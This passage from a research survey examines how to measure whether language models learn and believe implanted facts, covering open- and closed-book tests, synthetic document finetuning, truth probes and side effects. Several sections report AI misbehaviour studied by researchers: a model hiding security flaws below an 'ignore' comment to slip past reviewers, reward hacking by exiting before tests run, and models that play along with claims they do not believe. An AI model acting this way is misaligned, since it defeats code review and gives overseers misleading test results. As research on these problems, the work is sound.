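A closed-book test should therefore record which order the training documents used and report the two directions separately. The reversed question also has to be fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid inverse. "Which town did settlers found in 1823?" has many correct answers besides Orrisdene, so a model that names another town may still have learned the fact.

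## Open-book tests and how to read the two scores together

An open-book test is mainly a control. If a model cannot answer a question even when given the passage, the fault may lie in the question, the grading or the model's reading, so failing the same question closed-book does not show that the model never learned the fact.

The untrained model's open-book score is also a practical ceiling for its closed-book score after training, because training a model on a text rarely helps it more than having the text in its prompt. But Llama 3.1 8B slightly exceeded this ceiling after task-specific Active Reading.

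A high open-book score is no evidence that the model has stored anything. *Mostly Reading* (2026) tests this with 150 LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each trained on a different Wikipedia article. With the article in the prompt, the adapter trained on it beat the original model, but a random adapter trained on another article gave 82% of that improvement. On a cloze test without the article, the random adapter gave only 2% of the matching adapter's improvement, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The adapters had mostly learned a shared way of reading articles, but someone who saw only the open-book scores would have concluded that each adapter knew its own article. Merging 16 or more adapters into one kept 87–89% of the open-book improvement but only 12–16% of the cloze improvement.

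Models with almost no stored facts can also do well on an open-book test. The three-billion-parameter model in *Knowledgeless Language Models* scored 3.8% on LAMA without a passage and 49.8% with one. Its ordinary counterpart scored 46.8% with a passage. The researchers hid names in the questions as well as in the training text, which would by itself lower the closed-book score, but the open-book score did not depend on knowing the facts.

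### Writing questions for both tests

A question suits both tests if it has one correct answer, is hard to answer without the passage but easy with it, and is worded the same way in each test.

Calderon and colleagues checked that each question had only one answer by giving it to a language model with web search. They discarded the question if the model returned several answers or needed clarification. Each fact had several questions, and they dropped the fact if any of its questions failed, so only about 2,200 of 5,000 candidate facts remained. They also excluded facts that change over time. For example, the passage and the tested model's weights could contain different answers to a question about a town's current mayor, both correct when written.

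The untrained model's closed-book score shows whether the questions are hard to answer without the passage. In *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026), it averaged 4.33% on one set of questions and 2.33% on the other. Ordinary reading tests are much easier to answer without the passage. When *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* removed the passages from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, models lost only 43% of their accuracy on average. At that rate, a model that scores 90% with the passages would still score about 51% without them, twice what random guessing would give. For QuALITY, the researchers first dropped every question that two of three screening models could answer without the passage. Eight other models still lost only 56% of their accuracy on the remaining questions, so a model that scores 80% with the passages would score about 35% without them.

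Checking that questions are easy *with* the passage is just as useful, but the FictionalQA experiments omitted this step. After training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 357 questions about trained events that it had missed before. GPT-4o had failed 24 of these even when given the document, so some of Llama's apparent learning probably reflects luck or a faulty answer key. *DR Pixel* (2026), which builds questions about research papers, includes this check by having a model answer each question from the correct evidence.

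Using the same wording is difficult because a question written from a passage often depends on that passage. When *New News* generated questions with OpenAI models, many made no sense without the news item, although the prompt had asked for questions that could stand alone. *DR Pixel* rejects questions with phrases such as "this method" and replaces names coined in a paper with general descriptions. Replacing names would ruin a closed-book question about an invented town, since a model needs the name "Orrisdene" to recall anything about it.

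The two tests must also use the same instructions and grading. If only the open-book prompt includes an instruction to answer briefly, exact-match grading will mark more closed-book answers wrong for being too long, and the passage will seem to help more than it does.

### NanoKnow: both tests on real facts

For NanoKnow, Gu and colleagues had to find out which answers the nanochat models could have seen in training. They searched the training data, about 97 million web documents, and took the 100 best matches for each question. If any of these contained the answer, a language model checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. A search for the best bakery in Paris might find the word "Paris" in a document about a song. This check removed about a tenth of the questions with a match. After it, 66.2% of the 3,610 Natural Questions items counted as "seen", as did 70.9% of 10,570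 questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia.

They then tested eight versions of nanochat in three sizes. In the open-book test, the prompt included about 200 words from a training document, centred on the answer. The averages below are for the seen Natural Questions items. An LLM judge graded the answers, so the figures differ a little from the exact-match scores given earlier for one of these models.

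| Parameters | Versions tested | Closed-book | Open-book | Gain in points | Average ratio of open to closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 3 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 billion | 2 | 22.5% | 48.4% | 25.9 | 2.1 |
| 2.2 billion | 3 | 27.7% | 52.4% | 24.7 | 1.9 |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the ratios that smaller models benefit more from a passage. The gains in points do not support this for the smallest models, whose scores rose from about 1% to 2%. When a closed-book score is that low, a few more correct answers can double it. On SQuAD the ratios were 4.4, 3.2 and 2.6, but the first is an average that includes one model whose score rose from 0.2% to 1.9%. On each dataset, the two larger sizes gained about the same number of points.

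Closed-book accuracy also depended on how often the answer occurred in the training data. For the larger models, it more than doubled between questions with 1–5 supporting documents and those with more than 50. The smallest models did not improve, which the researchers attribute to a lack of capacity to memorise. The open-book results suggest another explanation. Even when given SQuAD's original passages, the smallest models answered only 4–8% of the questions correctly, while the larger ones answered 74–78%. A model that can't answer a question when given the passage would score near zero closed-book even if it had memorised the fact.

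The ceiling depended heavily on the choice of passage. On the same SQuAD questions, the official 1.9-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% with an extract from its training data and 73.6% with the passage that people had written the question for. Web documents may mention the answer only in passing, and a 200-word extract can cut off the context. Similarly, in Abonizio and colleagues' tests on news, Llama 2 did about as well with the top-ranked article from a search as with the correct article, but much worse with five short pieces of text from the search. For a planted fact, a document kept out of training makes a better passage than a training document, because the model might continue a training document from memory instead of reading it.

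Gu and colleagues also gave the models SQuAD's original passages for the unseen questions. The five larger models scored 4–6 points lower on the unseen questions than on the seen ones according to the LLM judge, and 10–13 points lower by exact match. This gap may come from how the researchers sorted the questions, which was by searching for the exact answer text, rather than from stored knowledge. A long or unusually worded answer is less likely to turn up in such a search and is also harder to reproduce exactly, which would explain why the gap is much larger by exact match. One of the smallest models scored slightly higher on the unseen questions, 5.4% against 5.2%, according to the judge.

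Irrelevant passages, or distractors, lower the open-book score. One of the 1.9-billion-parameter models answered 55.1% of the seen SQuAD questions when it had only the extract with the answer. Adding four distractors between the extract and the question reduced this to 36.7%. With the same four distractors before the extract, so that the answer was close to the question, it scored 45.7%. With only a distractor, it scored 15.4%, slightly below the 16.9% it scored with no passage. A test of whether the model understands the question therefore needs a short passage without distractors. Adding them makes sense only if the researcher wants to know how the model would handle real search results.

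### Passages that contradict the weights

A passage about an invented town doesn't conflict with what the model learned in training, but a false version of a real fact does. If the passage gives 450°F as the baking temperature for a cake and the model answers 350°F, it may have read the passage correctly but used the temperature it learned in training instead.

Models can follow a false claim more often when it comes in a coherent passage than when it is a single sentence. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave three models of three to four billion parameters false statements about well-known facts, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The instruction-trained versions followed the claim 22–37% of the time when it was a single sentence, and 88–99% of the time when it came in a short, coherent passage, such as one describing Messi being drafted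 into the NBA. Versions that had only been pretrained followed the single sentence 65–87% of the time, so instruction training had made the models more resistant to bare assertions. The longer passage also repeated the false claim, so the higher rates could come from the supporting detail, the repetition, or both.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the conflicting results of two earlier studies to the quality of the evidence models were shown. In one, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers only swapped a name in a passage. In the other, models followed fluent text written to support the false answer 96% of the time.

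Telling a model to rely only on the passage does not fully solve the problem. In *Task Matters* (2025), every model with this instruction still did worse when the passage contradicted what it knew than when it didn't. An open-book test of a false claim therefore needs a full, coherent document, and a low score still has to be checked for answers that match the true fact. (Documents that state a claim and also label it false raise separate problems, which come up in comparing training with reading.)

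If a model has trained on a fact and also receives a passage about it, making the passage contradict the training documents can help show which source the model is using. Suppose the training documents date Orrisdene to 1823 and the researcher changes the year in the passage to 1847. If the model answers 1847, it is using the passage, and if it answers 1823, it is using its weights. A model that answers 1847 could still remember 1823, and its answer might well depend on whether the passage is a bare sentence or a detailed document.

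### How much of the gap training closes

To express how much of the open-closed gap training has closed, a researcher can calculate

share closed = (closed after − closed before) / (open − closed before),

where "open" is the untrained model's open-book score, so the denominator is the gap before training. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 30% closed-book before training and 55% afterwards, and scored 80% open-book before training. The gap was 50 points and training added 25, so it closed half the gap.

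*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) reports real scores of this kind for a model trained to imitate, without seeing a document, the answers it gave with the document in its prompt. One test used questions about 20 language-technology papers, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1 by how closely its words matched the reference. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.148 closed-book and 0.764 open-book. The paper's best method raised the closed-book score to 0.558, closing 67% of the gap, and a standard method raised it to 0.390, closing 39%. This ratio is most useful for comparisons like this one, where the model, questions and open-book score are the same. The 80% figure for EntiGraph is a similar ratio, but its open-book test used retrieved passages instead of supplied ones.

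Correcting for guessing doesn't change the ratio, because the correction subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number, and both cancel out. An LLM judge's errors also cancel out if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three conditions. Gains that have nothing to do with the facts do not cancel, so interpreting the ratio still requires the held-out questions used with FictionalQA.

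A low open-book score can make modest learning look impressive. If the invented model had scored only 40% open-book, a rise from 30% to 38% closed-book would close 80% of the gap, although the model would still get most of the questions wrong. The Active Reading result has a milder version of this problem. The closed-book score rose from 7.42% to 66.25%, which closes 101% of the gap to the open-book score of 65.85%. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 90.55% with the same pages. If that is closer to the share of questions that can be answered from the pages, training closed about 71% of the gap.

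The ratio is also imprecise when the test is short. If each of the three invented scores came from 100 questions, the ratio of one half would have a margin of error of roughly 23 percentage points in either direction, assuming the scores are independent.

Another problem is that training can change the open-book score. The adapters in *Mostly Reading* raised it. In *New News*, it often fell during training, so that a model got better at answering questions about the news without the article and worse with it. The researchers call this the "curse of overexposure". It appeared in most runs, and longer training often reversed it. A loss of general skills could also lower the open-book score. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that ordinary finetuning on new facts lowered scores on an instruction-following test by about 8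 to 15 points.

In the invented example, suppose that training teaches the model no facts and harms its reading, so that its open-book score falls from 80% to 50%. The gap between the two scores narrows from 50 points to 20, even though the closed-book score is still 30%. Using the open-book score from after training in the formula can also overstate learning. If the closed-book score rises to 55% and the open-book score drops to 60%, the formula gives 25/30, or 83%, instead of one half. If training had instead raised the open-book score to 90%, the formula would give 25/60, or 42%. It is therefore best to use the untrained model's open-book score in the formula and report the trained model's separately.

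### The four possible outcomes

A trained model's two scores can each be high or low. Every combination has more than one explanation.

| Closed-book | Open-book | Possible explanations | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model learned the fact, or it could already answer or guess | The untrained model's closed-book score; questions about held-out facts |
| Low | High | The model didn't store the fact, can't recall it, or linked it to the wrong subject | The source text up to the answer; other wordings; a comparison of wrong answers with other facts in the documents |
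| High | Low | The passage misled the model, training harmed its reading, or the closed-book test has a shortcut | The untrained model's open-book score; a shorter passage; a short-answer version of the closed-book test |
| Low | Low | The question, passage or grading is faulty, or the model reads poorly or refuses to answer | A stronger model with the same passage; grading by hand |

A low closed-book score with a high open-book score is the combination people most easily misread, because the model may have the fact but be unable to recall it. Developers hope for this result after removing dangerous knowledge, and researchers have checked for it with a paired test of 1,000 biology questions. To distinguish a missing fact from one the model can't recall, Calderon and colleagues supply the original text up to just before the answer, and the model either completes the sentence or answers a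 question about it. The supplied text may contain clues, so a model that never trained on the fact needs to take the same test for comparison. Letting models reason before answering also recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not otherwise know.

A model can also store an answer but link it to the wrong question. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) studied a system that converts a document into a LoRA adapter. The paper examined questions that a model could answer with the document in its prompt but that the adapted model got wrong without it. In 46% of these cases, the adapted model's wrong answer was the right answer to another question about the same passage, compared with 10% for the original model. These figures are not corrected for chance, but the adapted model had evidently learned some of the passage's content, which a test that only counted correct answers would have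 missed.

Average scores can hide such differences between questions. If a model gets 55 of 100 questions right closed-book and 80 right open-book, it may get anywhere from 0 to 20 right only without the passage. Sorting the questions into the four rows gives the exact number. The questions that the model gets right only without the passage are worth reading one by one, since they are the most likely to have a misleading passage or a shortcut.

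## Whether the model believes what it can recite

A model that has trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens may answer "450°F" in a closed-book test and still write a recipe that uses 350°F. It may also drop the new figure as soon as a user questions it. This is rarely a concern with an invented town, but an implanted fact usually contradicts a reference fact the model already knows. Researchers who use SDF therefore need to test whether the model believes the implanted fact or only repeats it.

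It is not clear that language models have beliefs at all. Wang and colleagues use a loose working definition, in which a model believes a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts. The result of a belief test therefore depends on which contexts the researcher tests.

### Four measures of belief

From each pair of universe contexts, Wang and colleagues generate four kinds of question (MCQ stands for "multiple-choice question"):

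| Measure | What the model receives | What counts as belief |
|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | A question about the implanted fact with four options | Choosing the option that fits the implanted fact |
| MCQ Distinguish | A question with one true and one false option | Choosing the false option |
| Open-Ended Belief | A question without options | A reply that an LLM judge finds closer to the implanted fact |
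| Generative Distinguish | Both universe contexts and a request to reason about which is more likely to be true | Choosing the false one |

MCQ Knowledge is the easiest test to pass because the true answer may not be among the options, so a model can do well just by recognising what the documents said. Generative Distinguish is the hardest because the model learns from the prompt that one account may be false and can reason before answering. Wang and colleagues expect both conditions to arise in real use, where a model may come across evidence for the true fact and reason about it.

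SDF raised scores on the first three measures for every class of claim. On Generative Distinguish, belief fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. One of the least plausible was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which would mean that doubling the distance between two objects divides the force between them by eight. Under the real inverse square law, the force is divided by four. After training on documents that assumed the false law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it to solve a physics problem. The same model recognised that gravity does not work that way when shown both accounts, so it had evidently kept the reference fact, and which law it used depended on the form of the test.

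A model may also act on a claim it can identify as false. Wang and colleagues implanted in a model the claim that human reviewers skip any code below an "ignore" comment, then instructed it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added such comments, even though its Generative Distinguish score for the claim was near zero. Putting the claim in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation, also led the model to add them.

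Other checks gave more support to the view that models believed the implanted facts. Telling a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles lowered its Generative Distinguish score only slightly. Translating the questions into other languages changed the results little, and further finetuning on mathematical reasoning did not weaken the implanted facts. Putting the true universe context in the system prompt reversed the answers on MCQ Distinguish but had much less effect on Open-Ended Belief and Generative Distinguish.

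### Telling belief from pretence

Wang and colleagues also gave a model without SDF training the false universe context in its system prompt. This worked at least as well as SDF for plausible claims but much worse for implausible ones. In a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, the author argues that a sentence in a prompt should not be enough to make a model believe something, so a measure that gives such a prompt a high score gives a false positive.

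The replication trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling. The scores were roughly in line with Wang and colleagues' results for egregious claims. The author then tried several prompts on the untrained model:

- Stating the claim in the system prompt scored poorly on everything except MCQ Knowledge.
- Adding ten examples of answers that went along with obvious falsehoods, such as Alexis de Tocqueville being the first US president, beat the finetuned model on all four measures.
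- Telling the model to pretend that the claim was true scored 100% on all four. The score stayed at or near 100% when the prompt also included the warning about having learned something false, or the true account.

A model that is only pretending to believe a fact can get full marks. Pretence is a less obvious explanation for an SDF model's answers, because nobody tells it to pretend, but training could still teach it to play along. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that working out what a finetuned model believes is ultimately much the same problem as working out what an ordinary model believes. They also find that a prompt can sometimes appear to change a model's beliefs as well as what it says. If prompts can change beliefs, a prompted model's high score is not always a false positive, although it clearly is when the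 prompt tells the model to pretend.

The replication tested the false claim that bleach is a good sports drink, chosen to give a model a reason not to play along. A model trained to avoid harm should warn a user who is about to drink undiluted bleach, unless it really believes that bleach is safe. The test was inconclusive. A commenter pointed out that the finetuned model scored low on Open-Ended Belief and Generative Distinguish for the bleach claim, so it had not learned the claim well. The replication also found that the reasoning model R1 would comply with harmful requests in an invented scenario even when the prompt labeled it as fiction, so the prospect of harm evidently does not always stop a model from playing a role.

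### Belief depth

*Believe It or Not* uses more demanding tests. It defines *belief depth* as how much an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining, and divides it into three parts. *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, and *robustness* is whether the model maintains it under scrutiny and argument. The third part is whether the model represents the fact internally in much the same way as things it knows to be true.

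The researchers tried to implant each of their 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct using three methods: prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence claims and edited the model's weights to match them.

They tested generality with three kinds of task. In *downstream tasks*, the model had to do a job where the fact was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven. Questions about *causal implications* covered a consequence of the fact without mentioning it, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. *Fermi estimates* are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot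 they run.

An LLM judge decided whether each response fitted the implanted fact or the reference fact better. Prompting and SDF did well on most claims, but less well on egregious ones. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. In one SDF model, the false law of gravity even affected an estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The scores exclude responses that the judge found ambiguous, so they do not measure how often the implanted fact had no clear effect.

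SDF succeeded on these tasks even though they look nothing like the training documents. But prompting also did well, so these tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is going along with its prompt.

SDF does not always affect behaviour so widely. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used it with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions, but not their behaviour on downstream tasks. Finetuning on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did affect behaviour on a downstream task that measured gender bias. The SDF results may differ from those in *Believe It or Not* because a maintenance budget depends directly on an oven's temperature, whereas few tasks depend so directly on a general attitude to factory farming.

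### Argument and reflection

Before these results, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit had argued that implanted facts would be brittle. He compared SDF models to Communist Party members in Soviet Russia, who learned what *Pravda* printed and repeated it when required, without necessarily believing it. A model might similarly give the implanted answer while keeping track, at some deeper level, of which documents had sounded synthetic. Kulveit expected that reflection might expose many of the facts as lies.

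Samuel Marks, who worked on both SDF studies, replied that SDF trains the model on text resembling web pages and does not train the chat assistant to recite anything, yet the assistant comes to hold the claim as well. He added that models still gave the implanted answers when told about the technique and asked for the truth. Kulveit answered that models can repeat common misconceptions but come to doubt them with some guidance. They agreed that only experiments could settle the matter.

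*Believe It or Not* supports Marks on most claims. The researchers warned models that they had just been finetuned on something false, asked them to find the errors in a passage that assumed the implanted fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. The warning had little effect on SDF models but made prompted models much less likely to affirm the implanted fact. In the debates, SDF models often tried to persuade Claude with details from the universe context, while prompted models often gave in.

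Egregious claims were less robust. A model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems could still identify it as an error when asked to critique a passage, much as Haiku had done when it saw both accounts.

The researchers also tested whether more reasoning would undo the training. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to examine its knowledge for contradictions. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways:

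- They asked for between 0 and 30 steps.
- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis.
- They told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced it to use a fixed number of tokens.

None of these consistently reduced belief. In one response, Qwen noted that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early, and beyond about 1,200 tokens it mostly repeated itself. The researchers suspect that training a model to reason does not teach it to question what it firmly believes. If so, the result may be due as much to the limits of Qwen's reasoning as to the strength of the implanted facts, and a model that can reason productively for longer might do better.

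Kulveit also objected that SDF misuses a source of information that a model has reason to trust. Pretraining text is full of errors and propaganda, but developers choose finetuning data deliberately. Marks thought this mattered mainly for widely used models, and that developers could disclose their use of SDF to those models. Similarly, a virology professor could warn students that the course would include some false information to hinder misuse, without losing their trust on other subjects. Kulveit replied that this disclosure might make a model distrust everything from its developers. Marks conceded that models in public use might also distrust their developers, because they might suspect they were research models.

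### Truth probes

Since a model can pretend in its answers, researchers also examine its activations. To build a simple truth probe, they run the model on statements known to be true or false and record its activations, *h*, for each one. They then calculate

*w* = average *h* for true statements − average *h* for false statements.

The probe estimates the probability that a new statement is true as *σ*(*w* · *h*), where *w* · *h* measures how far the activations point in the "true" direction and *σ* converts this to a number between 0 and 1.

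Wang and colleagues built a probe of this kind from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish translations. It averaged 95% accuracy on unrelated statements about city locations and number sizes. They then tested it on statements made by attaching each answer to its question. After SDF, the probe classified many statements that agreed with implanted facts as true, and many that agreed with reference facts as false.

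*Believe It or Not* found the same for most claims in Llama 3.3 70B, using a probe trained on general knowledge. But prompting changed the probe's output in the same way, even though prompted models often abandoned the claim under pressure. Such a probe may therefore detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, which a system prompt can change.

Another way of reading the activations did distinguish the two methods. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, mainly study how to train one model to accept any claim in its prompt, but they also tested ordinary SDF models. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make the model more likely to produce, and counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original Qwen3-8B, these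 words appeared far more often with a false claim in the prompt than with no claim. An SDF model showed this increase for other false claims, but not for the claim it had trained on.

This suggests SDF changes more than a prompt does. The comparison is imperfect because the original model would not go along with the false claims, so the researchers measured it on text written by another model. But they found similar results when the models only read the prompt. They also warn that a measure of belief becomes less trustworthy once researchers train a model to score well on it, since the model may learn to hide signs of disbelief.

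### A probe trained on implanted facts

A standard probe shows whether a model represents implanted facts more like truths or falsehoods, but not whether it represents them differently from genuine knowledge in some other way. To check for such differences, *Believe It or Not* implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts that it had not implanted. The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject.

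Keeping one subject out meant that the probe could not succeed just by learning that 450°F was wrong. It had to find a difference that applied to other subjects too. Without the 20 true implanted facts, the probe could have separated the false facts just by detecting that they came from synthetic documents.

The probe identified most of the implanted false facts, but it missed all of those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it. It probably missed them because they contradict little or nothing that the model has learned. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law has also learned much physics that depends on the inverse square law, and the conflict may show in its activations. The model never learned what really happened in events after the cutoff, so the false versions have no stored truth to conflict with. The three misses on earlier events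 are therefore more notable, but they come from a sample of only five. When the researchers left the true implanted facts out of the probe's training, the probe caught more of the false claims about earlier events.

A model may believe an implanted fact even if a probe can pick that fact out. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into interpretable features, to see what the probe relied on. Some features concerned truth and falsehood. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, which could mean that the model represents implanted facts somewhat like suppositions. Another group responded to how normal or conventional a statement was, but this may only reflect how often the synthetic documents use words expressing surprise. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also found traces of SDF in activations on unrelated text,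 where the truth of the claim was not at issue, so a probe may be detecting signs of the training rather than disbelief.

The researchers note that a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF might still use such traces to work out which of its facts were planted.

Fabien Roger, who helped write both Wang and colleagues' study and the one on facts in the prompt, proposed a stricter test in an online discussion of SDF. A researcher would teach a model 100 false facts, train it on 50 of them to tell implanted facts from true ones, and test it on the other 50. Training is an efficient way to make a model actually try to find the false facts. Roger thought the behavioural tests were decent evidence for the models of the time but would not be trustworthy for a powerful model that understood its situation. He expected Wang and colleagues' models would fail this stricter test.

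The probe experiment resembles a weaker version of this test. It looks for a single linear difference in one layer, whereas Roger's test could use anything in the network, so a fact that passes the probe experiment might still fail Roger's test. If a model could not pick out the remaining 50 facts, that would be strong evidence that it held them as it holds other facts. If it could, the reason might be either disbelief or some harmless trace of the training, so Roger's test would also need true implanted facts as a control.

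### Damage to other beliefs

SDF can also affect what a model believes about other subjects. The LessWrong post *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that a probe separated true from false statements less well after SDF, although the unfamiliar kind of text may explain much of this. Refitting the probe after training did not remove the change. In the smaller model, false statements became more plausible, while in the larger one, true statements mostly became less plausible. For example, after training on documents in which the answers to sums depend on location, the larger model's average probability for true statements fell from 0.90 to 0.70.

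For each false claim, the post also tested 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, and their negations. In the larger model, the claim about sums raised belief in the related statements by 0.16 and lowered belief in their negations by 0.26. The false baking instructions barely changed belief in the related statements, although belief in the baking claim itself rose sharply. A model can evidently accept a claim without adjusting related beliefs.

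Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a larger side effect that they call *reality drift*. They asked models whether various people, companies and substances were real or fictional, and measured the probability of the answer "real". The models had trained on synthetic documents about four unusual behaviours, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare. In Qwen3-14B, training raised the probability from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, and from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter. The trained models averaged 95% for invented names in the documents and 59% for made-up names that the documents never mentioned. Asking only about a name in the documents would therefore greatly overstate how much the model had learned about that name in particular. Testing invented names that are not in the documents as well reveals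 the problem, as held-out questions did with FictionalQA.

The training also made the models' preferences less consistent. Nutter and colleagues had models choose between pairs of items and calculated the average of

|2*P*(*x* over *y*) − 1|,

where *P*(*x* over *y*) is the estimated probability that the model prefers *x* to *y*. The result is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 1 if every preference is certain.

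To reduce the damage, they suggest *grafting*. Researchers usually apply SDF to a model that has already finished post-training. In grafting, they apply it to the earlier, pretrained model and then add the resulting weight changes to the finished one. If *θ* stands for a model's weights and Δ for the changes from SDF, the grafted model is

*θ*(post-trained) + Δ.

This produced the following results for five false facts in Qwen3-14B, with all scores out of 100:

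| Model | Belief in the false facts | Gap between real and made-up names | Consistency of preferences | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SDF | 9.8 | 87.3 | 65.3 | 78.9 |
| SDF on the finished model | 92.8 | 67.4 | 30.6 | 63.6 |
| The same training, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 60.3 | 33.1 | 66.3 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 80.5 | 60.1 | 78.1 |

SDF on the finished model implanted the facts more strongly than grafting did, so the row for training that stopped earlier compares the two methods at a similar level of belief. Grafting still did much less damage.

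Teaching a model something false does not seem to make this damage inevitable. When Nutter and colleagues gave a pretrained Qwen model the documents and then post-trained it, its belief in unrelated made-up names was only 5 points higher than a control model's, though this post-training was much smaller than a commercial developer's. Adding the document tag also removed most of the drift in the models trained on unusual behaviours, but it weakened those behaviours. The main experiments in *Believe It or Not* used the tag, so its models may have been damaged less. Sutradhar and Roger ran Nutter and colleagues' test on SDF models based on Qwen3-8B and found that these models also became worse at telling real names from invented ones.

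### Effects on later training

One might also expect a belief to influence what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model rewarded for making code pass its tests might make the program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned, meaning they also deceive people or cooperate with harmful requests in unrelated situations. Earlier work had prevented this spread by stating in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. Jose and Stastny asked whether SDF could implant the same idea beforehand.

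Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then passed tests adapted from *Believe It or Not*. It spoke more favourably of reward hacking, applied this view in related tasks and held to it in debates. It also approved more of its own reward hacking.

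Next, the researchers rewarded the model for solving 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model had to cheat to pass. The implanted belief did not work like the prompt. With the prompt, models learned to cheat but stayed about as well aligned as models that had never learned to. With the implanted belief, misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Five runs without the documents or the prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

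SDF could influence later training when it created a new association. Jose and Stastny trained a model on roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as preferring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. When the model then learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had this effect alone. The researchers conclude that SDF can add an association but does not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad behaviour in general.

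The attempt may have failed for other reasons. For example, the documents may have strengthened the link they were meant to break. One opens with a well-known example of an AI system exploiting its score, describes it as feeling like a warning, and then praises the practice. Training on the documents also raised misalignment on one test before the model had learned to cheat. The experiment used one model and one set of coding problems, and it concerned whether a practice is acceptable rather than a factual claim such as a baking temperature. Even so, the model had passed the belief tests, and its answers did not show how it would respond to further training, so a researcher who needs an implanted belief to shape later learning has to test for that directly.

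## Training on a document compared with reading it

In Jose and Stastny's experiments, permission to reward hack prevented misalignment when it was in the training prompt, but not when it was in documents the model had trained on. One of the prompts did not work reliably on the model trained on the documents, although the prompt only repeated information from them. Information can evidently affect a model differently depending on whether the model reads it or trains on it. But a one-line prompt and 56,000 documents differ in many ways, and a fairer comparison uses the same text for reading and training.

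*New News* compares training on a document with reading it, using short invented news items. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and the model has to calculate the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters did well on such questions with the news item in the prompt, but poorly after finetuning on the item. Finetuning on questions and answers that the model had written with the news in its prompt nearly closed the gap in mathematics and coding for the larger models.

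In these experiments, a model learned less from training on a text than from reading it. Training on some documents can teach the model the opposite of what is written in them.

### Documents that call their own claim false

*Believe It or Not* found that labeling a synthetic document as false had little effect on most claims. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested much more thorough warnings. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, and added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document saying that the content was false and nobody should believe it.

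They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, on the documents for each claim. They then asked 50 questions per claim, some of which challenged the model, and counted the answers that treated the claim as true:

| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
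| Finetuning on the documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Finetuning on the same documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The model mostly understood the warnings when it read them, but in training they reduced a 90-point rise by less than 4 points. Adding reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim also helped little. Mayne and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller, 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

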